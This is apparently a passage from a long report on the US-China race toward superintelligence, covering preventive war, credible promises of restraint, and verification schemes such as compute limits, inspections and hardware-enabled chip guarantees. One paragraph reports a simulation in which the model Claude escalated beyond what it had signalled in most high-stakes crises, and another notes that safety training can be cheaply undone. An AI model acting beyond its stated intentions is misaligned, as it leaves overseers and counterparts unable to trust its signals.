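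In the model, even the damage of nuclear war does not guarantee peace. But the model assumes that one side would win such a war and enjoy what remained. Leaders who expected to die, or who thought neither side could win, would still have good reason to wait. So the model is more useful for comparing fast and slow shifts than for predicting what a nuclear power would do.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a 2025 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American projects fairly closely, though a sudden improvement in algorithms could still surprise them. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could see the facts and misjudge what they mean.

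Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, expects that rivals could notice the most dangerous stage of AI development, when thousands of AIs do automated research. He says these AIs would probably need months to reach superintelligence, according to *Refining MAIM*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If he is right, surprised and panicking leaders are less likely to attack, but a planned attack is more feasible. Partial secrecy is dangerous because a government that suspects a hidden project has to guess how much time it has left.

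In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that this period of uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster but more open race could be safer. More openness would reduce the risk of miscalculation. But greater speed would worsen the commitment problem, because both governments could see the shift coming and still have too little time to agree on compensation.

**No second chance.** States often keep agreements because they will need each other's cooperation again. Suppose a deal is worth 3 a year to each government. A government that secretly breaks it gets 4 that year, but the deal then collapses and both get 2 a year from then on. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before (*δ* = 0.9), all later years together count nine times as much as the present one, so the government that cheats gains 1 now and loses the equivalent of 9 later.

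Now suppose the breach might instead give the cheat a decisive strategic advantage, worth 5 a year from then on. Cheating is the better choice if the chance of gaining that advantage is above about 30 percent. A victim that has lost all its power cannot punish the cheat, so the threat of punishment is a deterrent only if the breach might fail.

Fearon compares rivals in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet many times does not deter them, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate. Abraham and colleagues found that a threat to race permanently after a breach could make a deal much more stable. But that threat works only if the victim of the breach can still race.

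Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards, because other countries could no longer put effective pressure on it. The United States might still choose restraint, since subduing China could be costly even if success were certain, and could mean losing the benefits of trade. But China would then depend on American interests staying the same.

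The commitment problem can ruin a deal without causing a war. A country that expects its rival to break its promises after winning may simply refuse to slow down. China, for example, could keep racing without inviting the immediate retaliation that an attack on American data centres would invite. Failure to agree is therefore much more likely to lead to a continued race than to a war.

### Would either side really attack?

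Researchers disagree about how likely a preventive attack is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash examine how the conditions that push states towards preventive war apply to AGI. They think an attack is unlikely. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider the use or threat of force much more likely. In their view, a superpower would not remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance, and would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's projects first.

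Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. States already carry out cyberattacks on each other, but no nuclear power has bombed another's computing industry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that their intelligence would probably not be good enough to justify starting a war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also argues that AI progress has no red line that everyone would recognise, as they would a nuclear attack. A lead in AI may grow a little every month without any one step seeming worth a war.

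Delaney tried to put numbers on the chain of events, taking China as the side that fears losing:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

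Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that Chinese threats or attacks would hold the United States back. The same figures imply a 42 percent chance that China would attack in some form, and a 17 percent chance that it would attack and the United States would not back down. These numbers are personal judgements, and the steps are not really independent, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back. The middle step includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, so 42 percent is not an estimate of the chance of war.

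Delaney's estimates and RAND's scepticism are closer than they appear, because China could be fairly likely to sabotage an American project and still very unlikely to bomb one. But limited sabotage could escalate into a war that neither side had planned.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war to stop a rival's research that looks harmless, since both have nuclear weapons. An attack might also fail to destroy the AI programme. But they point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

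American leaders have also considered preventive war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship, and that Americans would then have to consider whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment. Powell uses the letter to show that even a stable balance can tempt a state to attack if maintaining it costs more than war would. The United States never launched that war, although it had a large nuclear advantage at the time. This is some evidence that leaders hold back from preventive war, but superintelligence might threaten to end China's power permanently, and the Soviet arsenal posed no such threat to American power.

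A deal also depends on whether leaders believe in the threat before it is too late to act. According to Import AI, a newsletter, the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* found that the chance of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. This creates a dilemma for researchers who warn governments about AI, because officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have no reason to attack over it but also little reason to make a deal or insist on safety.

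Leaders' fears may not be well founded, as Karl Mueller notes in the same collection as Kreps. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, *p*₂ would fall much less than many people expect. A government would be most likely to attack if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself and expected its own nuclear weapons to become useless within months.

Peace may be holding for now because governments doubt that AI could give a rival a decisive advantage, but that doubt is a poor long-term safeguard. A sudden gain by its rival is the evidence most likely to convince a sceptical government, and by then there may be little time to negotiate. Delaney expects Chinese leaders to become much more aware of AI's importance in the coming years, but thinks they may still find it hard to accept that it could give one side a decisive advantage. If they accept this only when the United States is about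 to gain one, they will have less time to bargain and may think they must either attack or give in.

Even when the conditions for war exist, leaders may avoid it. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute leads to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, nevertheless argues that the risk is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem. On present evidence, a deliberate missile attack on the other side's data centres seems unlikely while both governments trust their nuclear deterrents, but covert sabotage seems much more likely.

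These risks could combine in Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Delaney notes that a Chinese attack on AI facilities in the United States would seem less extreme if the two powers were already fighting over Taiwan. A government that would never start a war over AI might still attack its rival's data centres during a war that began for another reason.

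## How a promise of restraint can be made believable

Suppose an American president announced that the United States would never use superintelligence to conquer or subdue another country. If Beijing believed this, it would have much less reason to sabotage American data centres. Patell and Guest call this policy "restraint". The United States would keep building powerful AI but commit not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

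Restraint toward China is meant to spare the United States a war, though it may look like a favour. During the Cold War, American planners sometimes designed their nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war. A promise of restraint is hard to make believable because nobody could enforce it once the United States had pulled far ahead in AI.

### Why words are not enough

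A president who secretly meant to dominate China would make the same announcement, to avoid an attack while the United States was still vulnerable. The announcement is *cheap talk*, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Still, Patell and Guest think that regular meetings over several years could give Beijing some evidence of what American officials want, and help Washington find out whether China believes American promises. But what officials want today is a poor guide to what they would do with overwhelming power.

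A record of cooperation can also leave a country's intentions in doubt. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a China with hostile aims would have done the same, because cooperation let it grow without provoking opposition. American observers knew this, so they could not tell whether China's aims were hostile. With AI, it is China that would have to guess what the United States would do once nothing held it back.

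A *costly signal* is an action whose cost gives others reason to believe what it conveys. If only a sincere American government would send the signal, it is *separating*, and China learns that the government is sincere. If an aggressive government would send it too, it is *pooling*, and China learns nothing about American intentions. A pooling signal can still prevent a war if its cost would stop even an aggressive government from breaking its word.

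Yoder argues that it is generally harder to reassure a rival than to threaten one. A government that intends to fight can stake its reputation on a threat without giving anything up, because it expects to carry the threat out. Reassurance usually requires a sacrifice. A country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour also becomes more vulnerable to the others, so even a sincere government may offer only small gestures, which an aggressive one can easily copy. Reassurance is harder still for a state whose power is growing, because a state that cooperates while it is weak may stop once it is strong, whereas one that is willing to fight while weak will be at least as willing later.

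### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can send. They can tie their hands, so that they will suffer later if they break a commitment, or sink costs by spending money they can't recover. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more by sorting costs by when a government incurs them and whether they depend on what it does afterwards.

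| | Cost is the same whatever the government does | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: building facilities to test AI systems | Reducible cost: placing AI chips in another country, which keeps them if the promise is broken |
| Paid later | Installment cost: tracking the use of chips in data centres year after year | Tied hands: publicly vowing to respect other countries' sovereignty, at the risk of losing a good reputation |

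The examples of sunk and installment costs come from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It was an early attempt to apply all four mechanisms to AI, and it dealt with the intentions of the time, such as how armed forces would use AI and how companies would release language models. A country that pays for testing facilities shows that it takes safety seriously today. The kind of cost it has incurred matters much more when judging whether it would show restraint after gaining a decisive advantage.

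CSET also warned that signals can do unintended harm. When American officials promote "democratic AI", they may alienate partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Companies' interests may also differ from their government's, so a promise from the White House would be more believable if the leading AI companies made compatible promises.

Quek tested the four costs on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and had incurred, or would incur, a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A high cost of any kind made the threat more believable, but a low cost did so only if it was reducible. President Kennedy incurred a reducible cost during the Cuban missile crisis when he evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo. The evacuation had an immediate cost but would have made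 a war less costly, so it made his threat to fight more credible.

A promise of restraint requires the opposite arrangement, in which a government recovers what it has paid by *not* attacking. Patell and Guest think this is possible but note that it has few precedents. Participants in Quek's experiment judged only threats, so its results offer limited support for using reducible costs to make promises credible.

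### What each kind of cost would achieve

Patell and Guest's model has three steps:

1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a signal of cost *m*.
2. China sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war, which would cost each side *c*.
3. If there is no war, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate China. Domination is worth *V* to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

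Peace without domination counts as 0 for both countries. China would rather fight than let the United States dominate it. Let *V* be 100 and *c* be 20, and suppose that China attacks unless it sees the signal. The United States then gets the following:

| What happens | Restrained government | Aggressive government |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, so China attacks | −20 | −20 |
| It pays a sunk cost and does what it prefers later | −*m* | 100 − *m* |
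| It ties its hands and keeps its word | 0 | 0 |
| It ties its hands and breaks its word | −*m* | 100 − *m* |

China cannot tell whether a government is sincere from its willingness to pay a sunk cost. A restrained government gains only by avoiding a war, so it will pay at most 20 for China's trust. An aggressive government avoids the same war and also gets to dominate China, so it will pay up to 120. Both would pay 15, but only the aggressive government would pay 50, whereas China needs a signal that only the restrained one would send. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the government pays them however it behaves.

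Tied hands can work because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its word. If the penalty is 60, an aggressive government will make the promise, break it and still come out 40 ahead. If the penalty is at least 100, it gains nothing by breaking the promise. Both types then refrain, so China doesn't need to know which type it faces.

This signal cannot separate the two types in the basic model, because an aggressive government can always make the promise and then keep it if the penalty for breaking it is too high. Keeping the promise gives it a payoff of 0, which is better than the −20 it would get from a war.

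Separation is possible only if an aggressive government also fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because China might catch up and threaten it in turn. After making the promise, it can either break it and get 100 − *m*, or keep it and get −*r*, where *r* is the loss it expects from holding back. It will choose war over making the promise only if neither option is better than war's payoff of −20. The penalty *m* must therefore be at least 120, and *r* must be at least 20.

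It would be strange for a government to prefer an immediate war to a promise it could keep in peace, and to admit this to a rival that was ready to attack. Penalties therefore seem more useful for restraining an aggressive government than for exposing one. Even restraining it becomes harder if it dislikes holding back. If *r* is 10, for example, the penalty must be at least 110 to make the government keep its word.

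Reducible costs have the same thresholds as tied hands, but the government gives up the 100 or 120 at the start and gets it back by keeping its promise. The practical advantage is that nobody needs the will or the means to punish a country that has just become far stronger than all the others.

### Penalties that shrink and leaders who change

This assumes that the gain from domination and the penalty keep the values they had when the government made its promise. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why they might not. One is the *power shift* problem, in which penalties that look large today become small compared with what AI later makes possible. If domination turned out to be worth 1,000 instead of 100, a penalty of 120 would take away only 12 percent of the gain. Similarly, a fine that would hurt today's American economy might be trivial if AI had made that economy many times larger.

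Damage to a country's reputation is especially likely to stop working as a deterrent, since a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need other governments' cooperation. Patell and Guest think such a country would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have led the world in prosperity, but they doubt this loss would be enough to make a promise credible.

American voters may not punish a broken promise of restraint either. According to Yoder, publics tend to punish leaders more for making concessions than for being tough, and experiments have found that voters punish broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Patell and Guest, however, cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that the risk of losing face can make assurances credible. But even if Takei is right about ordinary promises, a president would have to care more about public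 disapproval than about permanent supremacy over China. Allies might object more strongly, but Yoder notes that their anger matters only if they can manage without the alliance, and allies who also fear China may not be angry.

The other difficulty is *type shift*, a change in what the government wants. The president who makes the promise may be sincere, but a successor may not be, and even the same president might change once domination became easy. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a restrained government becomes aggressive before it gains its advantage and then uses it. If domination would cost China an amount *V*_B, China will keep the peace only as long as

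*p* ≤ *c* / *V*_B

If China would lose 20 from a war and 200 from being dominated, it would prefer war once the chance of domination passed 10 percent. If Washington had a 3 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance would pass that limit within four years. A penalty larger than any government's gain from domination would remove this problem because it would also restrain new leaders. Such a change in a government's intentions, called type shift, therefore most weakens promises that rely on the good character of the people who make them.

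One of Patell and Guest's weaker suggestions is to appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. No candidate has a record of handling this much power, and a leader who is reliable in small matters may not be reliable in large ones. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which AI models first signalled their intentions and then acted. At low levels of escalation, the actions of Anthropic's model Claude matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had signalled in at least 60 percent of cases. Human leaders may behave differently from language models in a simulation, but a rival would have good reason to fear the same pattern.

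### Rules for AI systems and for presidents

Washington could start soonest on measures that change the rules for its AI and its armed forces. Developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how an AI system should behave. They could add a clause requiring the system to respect the sovereignty of other countries, a principle the United States has endorsed in the UN Charter. If every powerful American system refused to help subjugate another country, the government could not use those systems for that purpose even if it wanted to. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that removes an option altogether.

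Present methods are far from achieving this. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can undo much of its safety training for little money. China would need evidence that the government had not altered the model and had no secret model that lacked the clause. The clause would also have to cover research, because an AI that refused to plan an attack might still invent a technology that made one easy, and remain in place when AI systems helped build their successors. A method that could fix a principle in every future generation of AI would itself be dangerous, because someone could use it to make a bad principle permanent.

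A weaker version is still worth having. The government could publish the clause, require a public procedure for changing it, and limit access to any model that lacked the clause. These measures would not stop a determined president, but they would slow the president down, and other people would see what was happening.

Congress could also take more control over the use of force. The Constitution gives it the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking. Government lawyers argued that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits such operations to 60 days. A new law could require the president to consult Congress before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A president who then ignored Congress would probably suffer more political damage.

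The wording of a war powers law would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill would have required consultation for combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers in combat and be over in an hour. Covert action could also escape the law's limits, because a president can report it to only eight leading members of Congress or delay telling Congress. None of the recent bills to reform war powers has become law. Even a perfect law would help only if Congress wanted to stop the attack, which is doubtful if Yoder is right about hawkish publics.

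Some of these steps could also alarm China. If the Pentagon promised closer oversight of secret weapons designed by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that such weapons would soon exist.

### Chips abroad, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also examine three stronger mechanisms, which they consider speculative and politically very unlikely today. Under an *escrow* arrangement, a third party would hold something valuable and return it only if the United States kept its promise. If the agreement set a return date, an aggressive government could wait and attack the next day. AI chips could avoid this problem, because the United States could house a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them.

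It is hard to decide how large the deposit should be, because in the model it must be worth at least as much as domination, and no government would hand over that much. If a tenth of America's chips were abroad, a president who broke the promise would lose only a tenth of the country's computing power. But chips may hold their value better than money as AI advances, because AI runs on them. If most of America's chips were abroad, losing them might also prevent the United States from completing its attack. It might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and China at the same time, before the host could destroy them.

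Drexler proposed the second mechanism, *active shields*, in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. These are weapons with built-in limits that prevent their owner from using them to attack. A missile might fire only after detecting an enemy launch. Governments already accept some technical limits on their arsenals, such as locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but these locks restrain individual officers and not the government itself.

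China would be reassured only if it knew that the limits built into American weapons were real and that the United States had no large force of weapons without them. The weapons should also be secure against deception, since their owner might fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A limit on where a weapon can go is easier to enforce than one based on who started the war, because the weapon only has to determine its own position.

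A weapon could be threatening even if it never fired first, as the missile interceptors in Pimpale's scenario would be. Yoder adds that a purely defensive arsenal is most convincing when defensive weapons are less efficient than offensive ones, because only then is choosing them a real sacrifice, but that is also when a sincere government would be least willing to choose them.

The third mechanism, *automatic degradation*, would damage or lock important American assets if the United States launched a first strike, for example by cutting power to military data centres. Under the Iran nuclear deal, UN sanctions would similarly return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. An automatic penalty doesn't depend on other countries having the courage to impose it. But China could try to trigger it by faking evidence of an American attack, and a harsher penalty would make this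 more tempting. An override would reduce this danger but also give an aggressive government a way to escape the penalty. The United States could also build new systems outside the scheme.

Of the three, placing chips abroad seems the most promising, because the penalty does not require a machine to judge who started a war and the United States could keep using the chips it had put at risk. It would still fall far short of a guarantee. Every strong version of these measures depends on inspection or on checks built into hardware, because a limit that China cannot see will not reassure it.

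### When partial reassurance is enough

None of these measures would satisfy China if it were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Patell and Guest think China is unlikely to be so certain. It may doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States will gain it first, or that Washington would try to destroy another state. Each doubt makes waiting seem safer, so a promise may only need to reduce the remaining danger enough to make an attack unattractive.

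In the earlier example, China attacks if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of being dominated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the country to gain it, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then use it against China. Multiplied together, these give a 15 percent chance of domination, so China attacks. If legal reforms, public commitments and chips abroad cut the chance that Washington would use its advantage against China to 30 percent, the total would fall to 7.5 percent and China would wait. These measures would prevent a war even though China still saw a 30 percent chance that Washington would betray it after gaining the advantage.

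A war between nuclear powers would also do far more damage than the example assumes. If China would lose 100 in a war instead of 20, it would wait as long as the chance of domination was below 50 percent. China would probably hold back more because of this damage than because of any American promise.

Reassurance may not have to last forever. If China expects to catch up in AI or find another source of strength, it would need protection only until then. An escrow that lasted for several years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI could give the two governments time to negotiate a more permanent settlement.

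China could make American promises more credible by taking modest precautions of its own. Yoder suggests that a state facing a rising rival can *hedge*, opposing that rival to a limited extent whatever it promises. If China kept improving its AI and protecting its nuclear forces regardless of what Washington said, an aggressive American government would gain less by pretending to be friendly. However, Washington might mistake these precautions for preparations to attack.

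Partial reassurance is weak mainly because it relies on Chinese doubts that could disappear. If rapid progress convinced China that the first two chances were each 90 percent, it would wait only if it put the last one below about 12 percent. Washington would then have to reassure China much more strongly, just as it became more tempted to break its word. Measures that take years to set up, such as moving chips abroad, would have to begin while China was still sceptical.

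Being good at making commitments also carries a risk, because if the United States could reliably bind its future AI, rivals could demand that it bind itself in other ways too. Patell and Guest therefore favour methods that work for reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but would be of little use for extortion.

### Building trust in steps

Two governments might also begin with smaller risks and learn from each other's behavior. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that this can work if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Kydd uses the theory to discuss Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

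*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents the reasoning as a two-round game. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. A trustworthy player likes mutual cooperation best, while an aggressive one would rather exploit a partner who cooperates.

| Outcome for a player | Trustworthy | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
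| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, so if α is 0.5, half as much is at stake as in the second. Let *t* be the chance that the other player is trustworthy. If cooperating in the first round wins a player's trust, either type can expect to gain 2*t* from that trust in the second. But an aggressive player loses α on average by cooperating in the first round, while a trustworthy one loses only α(1 − 2*t*), because it values mutual cooperation more. Cooperating in the first round therefore distinguishes the two types if α is at least 2*t*, so that an aggressive player won't pretend to be trustworthy, and if α(1 − 2*t*) is at most 2*t*, so that a trustworthy player will still take the risk.

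| Chance that the other side is trustworthy | First-round stakes that separate the types, as a share of the second round's |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% to 25% |
| 20% | 40% to 67% |
| 33% | 67% to 200% |

Some suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. This is Kydd's answer to those who think states must always assume the worst. But the table also shows that the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low, so governments that could not measure the stakes precisely might easily choose a step too small to prove anything or too large to risk.

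Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all students, play the game for money. Kydd's mechanism worked, but less well than the theory predicts. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Even at those stakes, however, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time when each player had only a one-in-three chance of facing a trustworthy partner. Governments have more time and information than these students did, but also more to lose.

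For AI, the size of the last step is the greater problem. At 10 percent trust, the first round must put at least a fifth as much at risk as the second. A joint safety test or an exchange of research is worth far less than a fifth of the value of dominating the world, so an aggressive government would cooperate on both and wait for its chance to dominate. The two powers could raise the stakes over many rounds, but a sudden breakthrough might still make the last round far more important than all the earlier ones. Building trust in steps therefore has the best chance of working if AI power shifts slowly and the two governments take the larger risks before either is close to a decisive advantage.

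## Agreements that do not depend on trust

Rival governments may not have time to build trust in steps if the AI race moves fast. They could instead look for agreements that hold even if both sides would like to cheat, either because each side can detect a breach in time to respond to it or because each does better by complying at every stage.

### A limit on training, with inspectors

The most detailed design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, possibly for decades. Nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before it is trained, so the agreement would limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetical operations).

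| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in mid-2025, took three times the upper limit. Companies could keep running such models but could not train better ones.

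Inspectors can check these limits because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s running at full speed take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one, so a group small enough to escape the rule would be too slow for large training runs. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

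Better algorithms could undermine all of this. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the upper limit would produce a model that would take about 240 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of faster AI chips.

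The research ban would be harder to verify than the chip rules, because a few people with ordinary computers might be able to break it. MIRI relies on the number of experts being small. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, whom American and Chinese officials could interview, and governments could offer whistleblowers asylum and money.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. If another country tried to build superintelligence, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. This works less well if one of the two founders breaks the agreement, because it would veto action against itself and leave the other to respond alone. Gathering chips in known places would help the other founder know what to disable. But a government that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips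 and could start a forbidden training run almost at once. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might add a decade or more of warning, but MIRI prefers to keep the benefits of existing AI.

MIRI accepts that governments do not yet want such an agreement and that the United States would give up its lead by signing. It also admits that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. How often they would face that choice depends on the quality of inspection.

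### What inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely agree to limit weapons because inspections good enough to catch cheating often expose secrets that a rival could use in a war. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why these agreements are rare, since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

Their model shows how much detection a deal needs. Leaving out the discounting of later periods, a state that could arm in secret will comply if

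[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the surplus from the deal, which the rival can use to reward compliance. *G* is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheat, compared with having no deal, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

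Suppose *λ* is 10 percent, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If the weapons are worth 50, the rival must detect at least a third of unfinished attempts. If they are worth 100, it must detect 89 percent, and above 110 even perfect detection is not enough, because the cheat may succeed before anyone can respond. Superintelligence could be worth far more than 110. More frequent checks would lower *λ* but would also require more access.

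Inspections can also prevent a deal, because the inspected state may fear that what they reveal will be used against it. Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after the Gulf War, although it had little left to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubts about Iraq's weapons contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own weaknesses. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War arms agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside the other's territory.

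A large AI data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, spies and the armed forces. Inspectors who studied the centre's chips and network traffic would also learn how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis and where its bottlenecks were (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). AI makes this worse because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from the same records, including those inspectors stored years earlier. The inspected country then shares less, which makes its rival less certain and leads it to ask for more information.

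Daley wants inspection methods that confirm compliance and reveal almost nothing else. Nuclear inspectors had some success with this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a device, developed for a 1987 missile treaty, that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement can show that an AI model is harmless, and methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept. This is a good reason to limit computation, which inspectors can count, even though it is a crude measure of danger.

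Whatever the technology, a government must still decide how much doubt to accept about a rival's compliance. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. For AI, Daley considers a more modest bargain in which each country declares its large training runs in advance but may still carry them out. This would give rivals warning but would not make them safe. A country that expected to keep its lead would have little reason to sign even this agreement.

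### Limits built into chips

Some of the checks that inspectors would make could be built into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small security processor to each chip and sealing both in a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could let outsiders verify what the chip had been doing without revealing the details. It could also block prohibited uses, such as training above an agreed limit.

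Each country would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. To guard against this, every device could contain two processors, one from each bloc, and shut down if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take chips apart at random. Testing one chip in every thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips.

Aarne and Petrie judge whether a deal is stable by asking how much the first country to break it improves its chance of winning the race. They set the value of the deal at 1 and the value of defeat or disaster at 0. A country keeps the deal if

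*U* × (1 − *d*) × *P* < 1

where *U* is the value of winning, *d* is the chance that a race ends in disaster, and *P* is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no disaster. With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, the deal holds as long as *P* is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56 percent, which leaves almost no room for a head start.

Fast detection can remove the incentive to cheat. In the game used earlier to compare racing with restraint, a country that raced alone won 90 percent of the time, and it gained by cheating unless the risk of disaster was above one in three. If early detection cut its chance of winning to 60 percent, it would not gain by cheating at any level of risk.

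Aarne and Petrie lean towards chips that only report, rather than chips that enforce the rules themselves. If one country breaks a deal based on reporting, the other can put its own chips to unrestricted use the same day, so *P* stays near 50 percent. If the chips enforce the rules and one country secretly finds a way around them, that country can race ahead while its rival's chips remain restricted. The advantage of enforcement is that a political crisis cannot turn into an all-out race overnight. Enforcement would be the better choice if a few hours of forbidden computing could be decisive, but Aarne and Petrie do not find that very plausible.

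The 74 percent limit is probably too high, because the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit falls to 68 percent.

### What works in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres and chip factories as deployable today, though visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding level of inspection, which would combine surprise visits with constant monitoring to detect deliberate deception, is not yet feasible.

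Finding hidden data centres is less certain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the claim that outsiders could detect a secret site with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s depends on a single analysis, and there is little research on how well a state could conceal one. Smaller sites may also be detectable, but nobody has established the lower limit. At MIRI's prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, and at full speed they would pass MIRI's upper limit in little more than a day. Because intelligence agencies might have no time to act once training began, they would have to find a hidden site during construction or follow the chips from the factory.

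Researchers have made more progress on checking chips whose location is known:

- A chip's response time to trusted servers can help show where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using this method first to catch smuggling, which would also test it for later treaties. It can reveal a violation but cannot stop one.
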